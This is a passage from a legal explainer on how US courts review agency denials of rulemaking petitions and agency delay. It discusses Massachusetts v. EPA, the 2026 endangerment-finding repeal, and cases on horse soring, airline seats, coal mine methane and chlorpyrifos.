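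Stevens replied that EPA had stated only that it did not believe standards would be "effective or appropriate" at the time. His argument is stronger. EPA had listed many unknowns without concluding that they prevented a judgment. It had also set the wrong threshold by emphasising that nobody had established the causal link unequivocally, when the Act required only that harm "may reasonably be anticipated".

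### What the Court ordered

The majority held that the denial was arbitrary and capricious, reversed the D.C. Circuit's judgment and sent the case back. It expressly left open whether EPA had to make an endangerment finding and whether policy concerns could influence what EPA did if it made one. On the remedy, it held only that EPA "must ground its reasons for action or inaction in the statute". It did not set a deadline or order an emission standard.

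The Court required EPA to give the petition a lawful answer. Any duty to regulate would come from section 202(a)(1), and only if EPA itself found endangerment. Later accounts often overstate the ruling. For example, *EPA invites Supreme Court to upend major climate precedent* (Chemnick and Clark, 2026) says it compelled the agency to control emissions.

The ruling still had a large practical effect, because EPA could no longer rely on the reasons it had preferred and had to address the scientific evidence. An administrator who still wanted to refuse would have had to either deny that greenhouse gases contributed to climate change or defend in court an explanation for not deciding.

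### The endangerment finding and its repeal

EPA made the finding in December 2009, ten years after the petition. According to the Congressional Research Service's July 2026 report *Clean Air Act*, an endangerment finding covers both the danger from the pollution and whether the emissions in question contribute to it. EPA found that six greenhouse gases in the atmosphere threaten the health and welfare of current and future generations, and that new motor vehicles add to them. Emission standards for cars and trucks followed.

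The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012. The Supreme Court reversed part of that judgment in 2014, but on other grounds, as the National Law Review's *Significant Step Towards Deregulation* records. The D.C. Circuit rejected another challenge to the finding in 2023.

On 12 February 2026 EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles and engines that depended on it. EPA concluded in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* that the "best reading" of section 202(a)(1) does not authorise such standards. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*).

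EPA justified the repeal mainly on legal grounds. JD Supra's *EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding* explains that the agency now reads "air pollution" to cover pollution that harms people through regional exposure, but not global climate change. EPA also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance.

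Its third argument was that vehicle standards are futile. Cruz and Lummis (2026), in *Brief of Senators Ted Cruz and Cynthia Lummis as Amici Curiae*, a court filing in support of the repeal, cite EPA's estimate that by 2050 the standards would change the global temperature by about 0.007°C and sea level by about 0.005 centimetres.

Arguments similar to all three came up in the earlier case. EPA had reasoned in 2003 that Congress would not have left it an issue as important as climate change without saying so explicitly. Scalia had argued that "air pollution" means impurities near the ground, and Stevens had answered that the Act refers to "the ambient air" without distinguishing between layers of the atmosphere. In its discussion of standing, the majority had also rejected the argument that emissions from American vehicles were too small a share of the world's total to matter.

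EPA maintains that the repeal is consistent with the 2007 decision. According to the American Public Power Association, EPA says the Court did not require an endangerment finding and held only that greenhouse gases meet the Act's definition of an air pollutant. EPA is right that the Court did not require a finding, but its claim that the Court held only this is much harder to accept, because the majority also held that "EPA has the statutory authority to regulate the emission of such gases" from new vehicles. EPA can argue that more recent decisions on major questions have changed the law, but lower courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent until the Court overrules it.

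### The new case in the D.C. Circuit

Seventeen health and environmental organisations challenged the repeal on 18 February 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. Their case, *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (No. 26-1037), now includes several other cases. In March, Massachusetts filed its own challenge, a second *Massachusetts v. EPA*, with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states support the agency.

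The court has not yet considered the merits. Some challengers wanted it to wait while EPA considered petitions to reopen the repeal. They complained that EPA had not let the public comment on the modelling behind its futility argument. A group of young people separately asked the court to suspend the repeal during the litigation, arguing that the repeal violated their constitutional rights and religious freedom.

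On 5 October the judges refused both requests and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). The refusal to suspend the repeal is weak evidence of who will win, because the judges held only that the young people had not met the "stringent" requirements for such an order. The other challengers had taken no position on the request.

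In the filings listed in the database, no one asks a court to overrule the 2007 decision. The D.C. Circuit could not do so, so EPA has good reason to argue for now that its repeal fits within the precedent. The senators' brief does not cite the decision. Someone could still ask the Supreme Court to overrule it if the case gets there. Roberts, Thomas and Alito, who dissented in 2007, are still on the Court, and every member of the majority has left.

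It is far from certain that the Court will overrule *Massachusetts v. EPA*. *Hot Take on the Endangerment Repeal*, a commentary critical of EPA, argues that the agency's reasoning, whatever EPA calls it, amounts to a case for overruling the decision. But it notes that the Court has usually been reluctant to overturn its readings of statutes, since Congress can amend a statute if it disagrees, and that neither the oil industry nor the electricity companies are enthusiastic about the repeal.

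The oil companies have reason to be cautious because, in a separate Supreme Court case, they want to stop Boulder, Colorado, from suing them for damage caused by climate change. The Justice Department has supported them. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) reports the department's argument that such suits would let state courts "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator" of greenhouse gas emissions. That is harder to argue if EPA has no authority over those emissions. EPA has nevertheless continued its repeals. In September 2026 it revoked most of a rule limiting greenhouse gases from fossil fuel power plants, and environmental groups sued within days (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*).

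The Supreme Court could accept EPA's new reading of "air pollution" and still let courts review an agency's refusal to make a rule, because EPA has now issued a final rule. Courts can review that rule without deciding whether a refusal to regulate is like a decision not to enforce the law. For someone petitioning another agency for a rule, a greater threat would be a decision that narrowed standing or adopted Scalia's view of the reasons an agency may give for postponing a judgment.

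## How good must the reasons for denying a petition be?

EPA lost in 2007 because its reasons had too little to do with the Clean Air Act. Agencies more often cite weak evidence, a minor problem or a shortage of staff when they deny a petition. Courts usually accept those reasons but have sent some denials back to the agency.

### What the standard requires

Justice Stevens was quoting the D.C. Circuit's decision in *National Customs Brokers & Forwarders Association v. United States* (1989) when he called review of a denial "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". The court required a "compelling cause" to intervene, such as a plain legal error or a fundamental change in the facts that the agency had considered before. It had taken a similar approach in *WWHT v. FCC* (1981), a suit against the Federal Communications Commission, where it said it would intervene only in "the rarest and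 most compelling of circumstances".

Courts review the denial of a rulemaking petition under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. In *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Lyng* (1987), Judge Williams explained that this standard covers a range of deference, and he placed refusals to start rulemaking at the high end. An agency therefore needs less justification in court for declining to make a rule than for issuing or repealing one, although section 706(2)(A) uses the same words for both.

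Much of the difference comes from the record, the file of documents that a court examines. An agency that makes a rule collects studies and public comments, and a judge can compare its explanation with them. When an agency denies a petition, the record need only contain the petition, the agency's explanation, and any comments it chose to collect. In *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro (2019) calls the result "soft look" review, in contrast to "hard look" review, the closer scrutiny that rules receive. If an agency claims to have more urgent work, the petitioner usually has nothing in the record to contradict it. Courts look more closely when an agency has compiled a substantial record and then abandoned the rule.

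Judges still check whether the agency understood its legal powers and whether its reasons fit the statute. They also ask whether it "adequately explained the facts and policy concerns it relied on", in the words of *WWHT*, and whether those facts have some basis in the record. They are more alert when a petitioner asks to amend an existing rule because the facts behind it have changed radically.

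The phrase about rare and compelling circumstances can be misleading because judges have used it for two different steps. Williams applied it both to overturning a refusal and to ordering an agency to begin rulemaking. In a 2017 case about aircraft seats, the D.C. Circuit applied it only to the order. The later usage is clearer. A petitioner who wants a remand has to find a serious flaw in the agency's explanation, but one who wants an order to begin rulemaking has to show why a better explanation would not be enough.

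### Evidence the agency ignored

Some trainers of Tennessee walking horses hurt the animals' front legs to make them step higher in the show ring, a practice called soring. One method is to fasten heavy chains around the legs. Congress banned the showing and sale of sored horses in 1970. In 1979 the Department of Agriculture prohibited chains above a certain weight, 8 or 10 ounces depending on the horse's age. It allowed lighter ones because evidence from three test clinics appeared to show they were harmless. The department promised to consider a wider ban if soring continued, and said it had commissioned a university study.

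Researchers at Auburn University finished that study in 1982 and found that ten-ounce chains, which the rule still allowed on older horses, caused lesions, bleeding and swelling. Chains of six ounces or less had no harmful effects. The department's own lawyers had already complained that gaps in the rule were undermining enforcement, and officials had drafted a ban on all such devices. They put the draft aside in 1982 to see whether the industry would regulate itself. In 1984 an official admitted that the permitted weights seemed inconsistent with both the law and the Auburn research, but the department still did not publish the ban.

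The American Horse Protection Association, which had asked for the ban, sued. It had made its request only in meetings and letters, never in a formal petition. The court treated those requests as a petition because the APA requires no particular form and the officials had understood what the association wanted.

The department's main defence was two sentences in an affidavit, in which an official swore to having reviewed the studies and said the current rule was believed to be the most effective way to enforce the Act. Williams held that this was not enough to show reasoned decision-making, particularly in light of the Auburn study. He also rejected the argument about self-regulation, which by 1984 was "too stale to justify continued inaction". An agency can reasonably wait to see whether an industry will solve a problem voluntarily, but the ruling implies that it must eventually look at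 the results.

The D.C. Circuit sent the matter back for a fuller explanation, and the department refused again. This time an official criticised the Auburn study at length, partly because the phase on ten-ounce chains had used only three horses. In *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Lyng*, the trial judge, Gasch (1988), found the criticisms baseless. The official had accepted another phase of the study that also used three horses, and had testified to having no evidence that a larger sample would have changed the result. Gasch set aside the provisions on chains and rollers and ordered the department to begin rulemaking, which judges have rarely done.

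The department then lowered the limit to six ounces. The association still wanted a complete ban, arguing that even light chains encouraged trainers to burn horses' legs with chemicals, and it won again before the trial court. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Yeutter* (Mikva, 1990). It upheld the new limit because the Auburn researchers had found six-ounce devices harmless and the department had considered the argument about chemicals. The association's lawsuits had led to a stricter rule, but the department still decided how strict it would be.

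### Facts that nobody could check

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for the safety of air passengers. In 2015 Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, petitioned it to set minimum seat dimensions. The group reported that the average distance between a point on one economy seat and the same point on the seat in front had fallen from 35 inches to 31, and to 28 on some aircraft, while passengers had grown larger. It feared that people would take too long to evacuate in an emergency. FAA rules require that airlines' larger planes can be evacuated within 90 seconds.

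The FAA denied the petition in February 2016. It replied that evacuation tests had succeeded with seats 28 and 29 inches apart, but it did not identify the tests. When the group asked for the studies behind the decision, the FAA listed reports that did not examine seat dimensions. In court it relied on the tests while withholding them as "proprietary".

Judge Millett (2017), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, accepted that an agency may sometimes keep confidential business information out of the public record. But the FAA had not offered the judges a sealed or edited copy or explained why it had to withhold everything. She wrote, "We cannot affirm the sufficiency of what we cannot see." The FAA's lawyer did not know whether the withheld tests had included larger passengers.

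The FAA also argued that seat size must be unimportant because its studies had left it out. Millett compared this to concluding that brushing has no effect on tooth decay from a study that recorded only how much sugar people ate. One of the FAA's own studies supported the petitioners. Of the ten variables tested, waist size had the greatest effect on how quickly people got through an emergency exit.

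Millett summarised the law by saying that the record "can be slim, but it cannot be vacuous". She stressed that the petition had raised a plausible life-and-death risk central to the FAA's responsibilities. An agency can say much less about a weaker petition. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FAA's denial of a petition from Exhaustless that raised concerns about air pollution. The FAA had noted that the petition presented no "immediate safety concern", a factor listed in its regulations, and the court found that reason adequate.

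Flyers Rights won only a remand, and the FAA refused again in July 2018. It had spent a year reviewing the issue and, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA refuses to regulate airline seating* (2018), it posted videos of evacuation tests by Boeing, Airbus and Embraer. Insurance Journal's *‘Incredibly Shrinking Airline Seat’ Not a Safety Concern, Says FAA* (2018) reports that the FAA said the exit doors, rather than the rows of seats, slow people down. Fortune's *FAA Says It Won't Regulate Seat Size or Legroom* (2018) reports that an FAA official also said there was no evidence that even a larger passenger would need more than a couple of seconds to leave a seat. The FAA had failed to give reasons like these, with some evidence behind them, in 2016.

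The group had more success in Congress, where it helped to secure a 2018 law telling the FAA to issue rules on seat dimensions by October 2019. More than two years after that deadline, the FAA had not begun, according to Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that represented the group in court. Flyers Rights asked the D.C. Circuit for mandamus, an order compelling the agency to act. The court refused in March 2023 because the law covers only dimensions that "are necessary for the safety of passengers", and the group had not clearly shown that any were, according to Justia's *In re* (2023). Flyers Rights had meanwhile filed a new rulemaking petition in October 2022, according to its *2023 Litigation and Regulatory Report Summary* (2023). More than seven years after the group's first petition, the FAA had still not made the rule, despite the group's earlier win in court and the 2018 law.

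### Other priorities

Courts are much more likely to uphold a denial when the agency says it has more important work to do. In 2010 WildEarth Guardians and other environmental groups petitioned EPA to regulate air pollution from coal mines, which they said produced 10.5% of the country's methane emissions. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to list any category of industrial source that, in the administrator's judgment, contributes significantly to dangerous pollution, and then to set standards for new sources in that category.

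EPA took almost three years to deny the petition. It did not claim that the mines were harmless or that it lacked power over them, only that it could not take up the question yet. It backed this up with figures. The budget of the office responsible had fallen by 12% in real terms since 2006, and its staff had shrunk. By September 2014 the office had to review or issue 45 national rules, and it was facing challenges to 15 others. EPA planned to begin with transport and electricity, which produced more than 60% of the country's greenhouse gases, whereas coal mines produced about 1%. (The petitioners' larger percentage was for methane alone.)

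The groups argued that EPA was avoiding a scientific judgment for policy reasons, as it had in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Judge Edwards (2014), in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, disagreed, describing the denial as a decision about timing that "easily passes muster". Timing alone cannot distinguish the two cases, since EPA had also argued in 2003 that regulation would be unwise "at this time". His more convincing reason is that EPA's priorities in 2013 served the purpose of the Act. Moving staff from power stations to coal mines might have left the air dirtier overall. The diplomatic concerns EPA raised in 2003 had nothing to do with reducing pollution.

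Edwards relied on *Defenders of Wildlife v. Gutierrez* (2008), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld an agency's refusal to set emergency ship speed limits to protect right whales. Officials were already working on a permanent rule and did not want to divert resources from it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted a related argument in *Compassion Over Killing v. FDA* (2017). According to Shapiro, the court let the FDA deal with a problem case by case while giving other projects priority over a new rule.

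Edwards did not say how long EPA could keep postponing action on coal mines. EPA had told the petitioners that it "may" start the process in the future, which did not commit it to anything. A later petitioner could argue, by analogy with the horse case, that an old reason no longer holds. But budgets stay tight and new deadlines replace old ones, so an agency can probably keep citing limited resources more easily than it could most other reasons.

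| Case | The agency's reason | In court | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lyng* (1987) | The existing rule was the most effective approach, despite contrary research | Remand for a better explanation | A second refusal, a court order to begin rulemaking, then a stricter limit but no ban |
| *WildEarth Guardians* (2014) | Too little money and staff, and larger polluters to deal with first | Denial upheld | EPA remained free to decide whether and when to consider coal mines |
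| *Flyers Rights* (2017) | Undisclosed tests showed that passengers could escape from closely spaced seats | Remand on evacuation, denial upheld on health | The FAA published test videos and refused again |

### "We have no authority"

Courts defer much less to an agency when it denies a petition because it believes it has no power to make the rule. Whether it has that power depends on what a statute means, but *Chevron* deference used to help agencies that wanted to do nothing. According to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Watkins, 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear a veteran's case, a district court in California upheld a denial in *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue* (2021) because it found the agency's reading of a statute "equally persuasive", though also "strained".

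Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves how a statute is best read. An agency that denied a petition because it misread its powers should therefore lose, even if its mistake was reasonable. Under *Chenery*, its lawyers cannot defend the denial in court with a reason the agency did not give at the time, such as a staff shortage, though the agency can give that reason on remand.

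Independent judgment may not help the petitioner, because judges may agree with the agency that it has no power to act. The major questions doctrine makes this more likely when a proposed rule would have vast economic and political effects. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine against an agency that had claimed too much power, holding that Congress had not clearly authorised EPA to set emission limits for power plants on the assumption that electricity companies would shift from coal to cleaner sources.

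A reluctant agency can use the same doctrine to its advantage, as EPA did when it repealed the endangerment finding. The agency argues that the requested rule is major and that Congress did not explicitly authorise it. The petitioner then has to find clear authorisation in the statute, rather than just offer the better reading of it. In principle it should not matter which side raises the doctrine, because it concerns what Congress meant. But a court first has to agree that the question is major, and many requested rules are too modest to qualify. Petitioners can also cite *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the majority rejected a similar argument about climate change.

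An agency can avoid this dispute by accepting that it has the power and declining to use it. Flyers Rights had also complained that cramped seats caused blood clots, stiffness and sore joints. Millett agreed that the FAA's authority over safety extends to at least some health problems, citing a 1983 ruling about first aid kits on planes. The group still lost on this point, because the FAA had promised to keep monitoring the effects of seats on "safety and health". Millett took this as an acknowledgement that the agency could regulate those effects. It had decided not to, citing evidence that dangerous clots were rare and no more likely in economy class than in business class.

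An agency may also misunderstand why Congress gave it a power. In the horse case, the department plainly had authority to ban heavy chains, but it seemed to think Congress had wanted a compromise between people who sored horses and people who objected. An official had passed on the industry's complaint that horses with lighter chains would lose "the desired gait". Williams found no such compromise in the Act, which Congress had "clearly designed to end soring", and he treated the misunderstanding as a further reason to reject the denial.

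### How often do petitioners win?

Most accounts of the success rate come from lawyers' readings of published opinions. In a 2014 ruling quoted by Watkins, the D.C. Circuit described its deference in these cases as "so broad as to make the process akin to non-reviewability". Shapiro finds that judges normally accept a plausible claim that the agency has other priorities, that a rule is unnecessary, that the science is not ready, or that there is no significant problem. He finds that agencies lose when they wrongly claim they lack authority, give reasons unrelated to their statutory mission, or offer an explanation that is not credible in light of the petition.

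A reliable percentage would be hard to calculate. Some agencies publish their denials in the Federal Register, others only on their websites, and some appear not to publish them at all, according to a 2009 article by Jeffrey Rosen that Watkins cites. ACUS found in 2014 that few agencies had official procedures for petitions, which suggests that their records are uneven too. Court decisions cover only the denials that somebody could afford to challenge. They also leave out petitions that an agency granted because it doubted it could defend a refusal, so a low success rate in court would not prove that review has no influence.

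### Should courts ask for more?

Shapiro argues that the present standard gives hostile administrations an easy way to deregulate. An agency that wants to repeal a rule has to overcome the evidence that justified it, but an agency that wants to avoid making a new one need only say that it is busy with other work. He points out that under President Reagan the workplace safety agency issued no new health standards for five years. In 2017, after President Trump told agencies to remove two rules for every new one, they took 67 deregulatory actions and three regulatory ones. Shapiro estimates that a significant rule takes at least 47 to 95 months to complete, so the effects of a few years of inaction can outlast the administration responsible.

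His legal argument is that Congress created agencies to protect people and the environment, so courts that stop an agency from exceeding its mandate should also stop it from neglecting that mandate. He wants judges to require more detailed explanations when an agency gives protective rules low priority.

Other scholars are reluctant to go that far because, as Rehnquist argued in *Chaney*, judges are badly placed to assess an agency's priorities. Shapiro counts Biber, Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule among these scholars. Sunstein and Vermeule's article *The Law of "Not Now"* (2014) considers when an agency may defer a decision. A court that favours the problem in front of it may also make people affected by another problem wait longer. Shapiro concedes that judges find it hard to check an agency's claims about its priorities, and that the claims may be honest.

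Judges can demand a fuller explanation without ranking an agency's priorities for it. In the coal mine case, EPA set out its budget, its deadlines and the relative size of each source of pollution in a letter of a few pages. An agency that is genuinely overstretched should be able to do the same, and one that cannot probably has not thought hard about the petition. The benefit would be limited, because an agency hostile to its mission could write such a letter too, but petitioners would at least have specific claims to contest.

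Stricter review might also lead agencies to ignore more petitions instead of denying them. Shapiro himself asks why an agency would offer a doubtful argument when it can go years without answering. Any reform of the standard for denials would therefore work better with firmer limits on delay.

### The veteran who asked the Supreme Court to change the standard

Hugh Campbell McKinney, a retired Army first sergeant, suffered a brain injury from a roadside bomb in Iraq in 2005 and had a stroke 21 months later. He filed a claim under an insurance scheme for injured service members overseen by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The Army rejected the claim because it considered the stroke a disease rather than an injury. The scheme's rules exclude most diseases but cover those that result from five hazards, including chemical and radiological weapons. In 2015 McKinney petitioned the VA to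 add explosives as a sixth.

He argued that a blast injury to the brain starts a "disease process", the same phrase the VA had used in 2005 to justify the existing exceptions. The VA denied his petition in 2023, eight years after he filed it. It reasoned that the scheme was for immediate injuries, that the change could threaten the scheme's finances, and that the statute covers only losses that result directly from an injury "and from no other cause". Medical experts had told the VA that proving a particular blast had caused a later stroke was nearly impossible.

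In January 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the VA's rules, upheld the denial. McKinney complained that the VA had ignored his central argument. Judge Chen found that the VA had answered it by explaining that explosions had a much weaker link to later disease than the five listed hazards did. The court called the delay "regrettable" but saw no proof of bad faith.

Watkins, McKinney's lawyer, then asked the Supreme Court to overrule the part of *Massachusetts v. EPA* that calls for such deferential review. He argued that the standard depended on *Chevron* and should have ended when the Court overruled that case. Stevens did cite *Chevron* in the relevant passage, but for the point that agencies may choose how to use limited resources. The D.C. Circuit had also adopted its deferential approach in *WWHT* three years before *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* ended deference to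 agencies on what statutes mean, but the Court said there that the APA still requires deference on policy and facts.

Watkins's argument from the text of the APA is better. Congress wrote a single arbitrary-and-capricious test, with no weaker version for denials. A defender of weaker review could reply that section 555(e) requires only a "brief statement" of the grounds for a denial, so Congress expected less of agencies there. But the APA also requires only a short statement with a new rule, and courts have come to expect far more. The strongest justification for treating denials differently is therefore the practical one about resources, which does not appear in section 706.

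Watkins also pointed out that the Court in 2007 had examined EPA's reasons much more closely than its description of the standard suggested. He quoted the legal scholars Amy Wildermuth and Kathryn Watts, who called that examination a "far cry" from highly deferential review. His observation is fair, but it weakens the case for overruling the decision. Lower courts can already follow the Court's example, as the D.C. Circuit did in the case about aircraft seats.

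McKinney might not have won even under a stricter test. The VA had given several reasons connected to the statute and had consulted doctors. Its weakest reason was that diseases might appear long after a blast. Its own rules cover losses up to two years after an injury, and according to Watkins it had cited a study in which strokes followed brain injuries by an average of 543 days. A stricter court might have sent the case back for the VA to address this, but the VA could still have relied on the difficulty of proving the cause.

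The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 1 June 2026 (Fed Circuit Blog, *McKinney v. Collins*, 2026). Such a refusal sets no precedent and does not mean the justices approve of the standard. McKinney had raised the *Loper Bright* argument only just before the Federal Circuit hearing, and that court declined to consider it because he had not briefed it adequately. Another petitioner could develop the argument properly from the start, but for now the deferential standard remains in force.

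## What if the agency never answers?

McKinney waited eight years for a denial, but a court could then examine the reasons for it. An agency that stays silent gives no reasons to compare with the statute or the record. It has usually made no final decision either, so the petitioner can only ask a court to order one. The parties then argue mostly about how long is too long, and Gavoor and Platt (2025) point out in *Agency Delay and the Courts* that the APA never defines delay.

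### What a court can compel

The limits on such orders come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). The Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land, had identified parts of Utah that Congress might protect as wilderness. Until Congress decided, a statute required the bureau to manage them "so as not to impair" their suitability. The Alliance, an environmental group, argued that the bureau was breaking this duty by allowing off-road vehicles there. It also relied on the bureau's plan for another area, in which the bureau promised that the area "will be monitored and closed if warranted".

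Justice Scalia rejected both claims for a unanimous Court. The APA's definition of agency action lists rules, orders, licences, sanctions and relief before "failure to act". Each of these is a specific act, so he read "failure to act" to mean a failure to take one of them. The law must also require the act, because a delay "cannot be unreasonable with respect to action that is not required".

The duty to protect the land set a goal but left the bureau to choose how to reach it. The Alliance suggested that a court could order the bureau to comply without telling it how. Scalia answered that a judge would then have to decide whether the bureau had complied, and would end up supervising its daily work. His example was a law requiring officials to run a New Orleans park to preserve "knowledge and understanding of the history of jazz". The claim based on the bureau's promise to monitor failed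 because land use plans normally state priorities that depend on future funding. Scalia predicted that if courts enforced these plans, agencies would write vaguer ones.

An answer to a rulemaking petition meets both requirements. Granting or denying a request is a specific act, and section 555(b) requires the agency to do one or the other. The D.C. Circuit applied that section in *In re American Rivers and Idaho Rivers United*, decided the same month as *Norton*. In 1997, conservation groups had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consult fisheries officials about the effect of dams on endangered fish. The commission argued that it did not have to answer because it did not have to do what the groups wanted. The court held that the commission had to answer either way and gave it 45 days to do so.

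A demand that an agency "regulate this risk adequately" meets neither requirement. It describes a result rather than an act, and a judge enforcing it would have to keep assessing the agency's performance. The tenants' association worried about heaters could get a court to order the agency to answer its petition on cut-off switches, but not to make household appliances safe.

A court can go further if Congress has set a deadline for a rule. Scalia mentioned a 1996 law that gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to issue regulations on connections between telephone networks. A court could have ordered the FCC to issue the regulations promptly, but could not have told it what to put in them.

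### How long is too long?

Courts usually judge an agency's failure to answer by six factors from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. In July 1979 consumer groups asked the FCC to decide whether AT&T, then the dominant telephone company, had earned more than it was allowed to and owed its customers refunds. The FCC collected comments by the end of that year and then took no action for almost five years. It twice told a congressional subcommittee chairman to expect a staff recommendation within months, but none appeared.

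Courts normally wait for a final decision so that the agency can apply its expertise and build a record. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that waiting serves neither purpose if the agency never acts. It also held that where a statute sends challenges to an agency's final decisions directly to an appeals court, claims about delay must go there too.

Judge Edwards then drew six factors from earlier cases, conceding that the resulting standard was "hardly ironclad":

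1. A "rule of reason" governs the time an agency may take.
2. If Congress has set a timetable, or otherwise indicated how fast it expects the agency to move, that may determine what is reasonable.
3. Courts tolerate less delay when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. Courts consider how an order would affect the agency's other work, especially work of higher priority.
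5. They also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how much.
6. They do not have to find any impropriety behind a delay to call it unreasonable.

In *TRAC*, the FCC promised to resolve the two disputes by November 1984 and June 1985, so the court did not order it to act or decide whether the delay justified mandamus. The court kept the case open until the agency finished.

Without a statutory deadline, petitioners have usually had to wait years before a court would intervene. A 2001 Ninth Circuit decision collected earlier rulings that delays of four and ten years were unreasonable, along with an eight-year delay in the D.C. Circuit's *Potomac Electric Power Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1983). A few months is very unlikely to be enough. In the D.C. Circuit's *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), opponents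 of a merger of television companies asked the full Commission on 20 March to review FCC staff's approval of the deal, and within days they asked the court to make it decide. The judges refused in July, after the request to the Commission had been pending for about three months. They noted that Congress had set no timetable and that a court in California had already ordered the companies to keep their businesses separate. The FCC had also said that it expected to decide by the end of the year.

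A statutory deadline makes a petitioner's case much stronger, but courts disagree about whether it is decisive. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had missed a 180-day deadline for deciding on generic drugs. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the agency was breaking the law but refused to order it to act, because an order would only have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the same queue. The Tenth Circuit took a stricter view in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), a case about habitat for a rare fish. The court held that an agency that misses a fixed deadline has "unlawfully withheld" action, and that a court must then compel it to act without weighing the *TRAC* factors.

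The Tenth Circuit's reading fits the APA better because section 706(1) lists action "unlawfully withheld" separately from action "unreasonably delayed" and says courts "shall" compel both. The D.C. Circuit's worry about queues is reasonable when hundreds of similar applications are waiting, but it matters less for rulemaking petitions because most agencies receive far fewer of them.

Gavoor and Platt call the *TRAC* factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective" and argue that courts have wrongly merged two remedies, mandamus and the APA's own power to compel action. In the July ruling, for example, the judges were considering a request for mandamus and used the *TRAC* factors to decide whether the delay was "so egregious" as to justify it. Section 706(1) of the APA requires only that a delay be unreasonable, which ought to be easier to show.

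Gavoor and Platt also expect the federal workforce cuts that began in 2025 to lengthen delays. Under the fourth factor, those cuts could help an agency in court, because it could truthfully say that it has fewer people to do the work, even though the government chose to make the cuts.

A court can put pressure on an agency by threatening to cancel one of its existing rules. The D.C. Circuit had told the FCC to explain the legal basis for its rules on what telephone companies pay each other for calls to internet providers. Six years later, the FCC still had not done so. In *In re Core Communications* (2008), the court set a deadline and ordered that the rules would lapse the next day if the FCC missed it. The FCC produced an explanation in time and kept its rules. This kind of threat usually can't help a petitioner who wants a new rule, because there is no existing rule for the court to cancel.

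### Sixteen years over one pesticide

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers have used on many crops, and researchers have linked prenatal exposure with harm to children's brains. EPA sets a limit, called a tolerance, on how much of a pesticide may remain on food. It may leave a tolerance in place only if it finds the tolerance safe. In 2007 the Pesticide Action Network and the NRDC petitioned EPA to revoke every tolerance for chlorpyrifos.

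| Date | What happened | Time since the previous step | Time since the petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2007 | The groups file their petition | – | – |
| 10 August 2015 | The Ninth Circuit orders EPA to answer | 7 years 11 months | 7 years 11 months |
| 29 March 2017 | EPA denies the petition | 1 year 8 months | 9 years 7 months |
| 29 April 2021 | The Ninth Circuit orders EPA to revoke or modify the tolerances | 4 years 1 month | 13 years 8 months |
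| 30 August 2021 | EPA publishes a rule revoking them all | 4 months | 14 years |
| 2 November 2023 | The Eighth Circuit sets the revocation aside | 2 years 2 months | 16 years 2 months |

The Ninth Circuit had refused the groups' earlier request for mandamus in 2013 because EPA had given a timetable for finishing by early 2014. EPA missed that date. In *In re Pesticide Action Network North America* (2015), the court called the delay egregious and gave EPA until the end of October. EPA responded by proposing to revoke the tolerances, but it still had to make a final decision. After further orders, the deadline for that decision became 31 March 2017.

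By then a new administration had taken office. Two days before the deadline, EPA denied the petition, saying the science was unresolved and it would keep studying the question. The court had ordered EPA only to make a decision, so the agency was free to abandon its own proposal.

The groups still could not go straight to court over the denial, because the pesticide law required them to file objections with EPA first. EPA left the objections unanswered for almost two years. In April 2019 an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit gave EPA 90 days to respond, and in July EPA rejected the objections.

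Judges finally examined EPA's reasons in *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021). By two votes to one, the Ninth Circuit held that EPA could not leave the tolerances in place for further study without finding them safe. It ordered EPA either to revoke them or to modify them and find the modified tolerances safe. The order was consistent with *Norton* because the statute itself required EPA to act on tolerances it could not find safe.

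EPA then revoked all of the tolerances. Sugar beet growers and other farm groups challenged the rule in the Eighth Circuit and won in *Red River Valley Sugarbeet Growers Association v. Regan* (2023). EPA's scientists had identified 11 crops on which the chemical might be safe to use, and the court held that EPA should have considered keeping those uses. In December 2024 EPA proposed to revoke the tolerances for all but those 11 crops.

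Most of the *TRAC* factors favored the petitioners, including a risk to children, and their statute put safety first. They still waited almost eight years before a court ordered EPA to answer them. A petitioner with a less demanding statute would probably do no better.

### The FCC's news distortion policy

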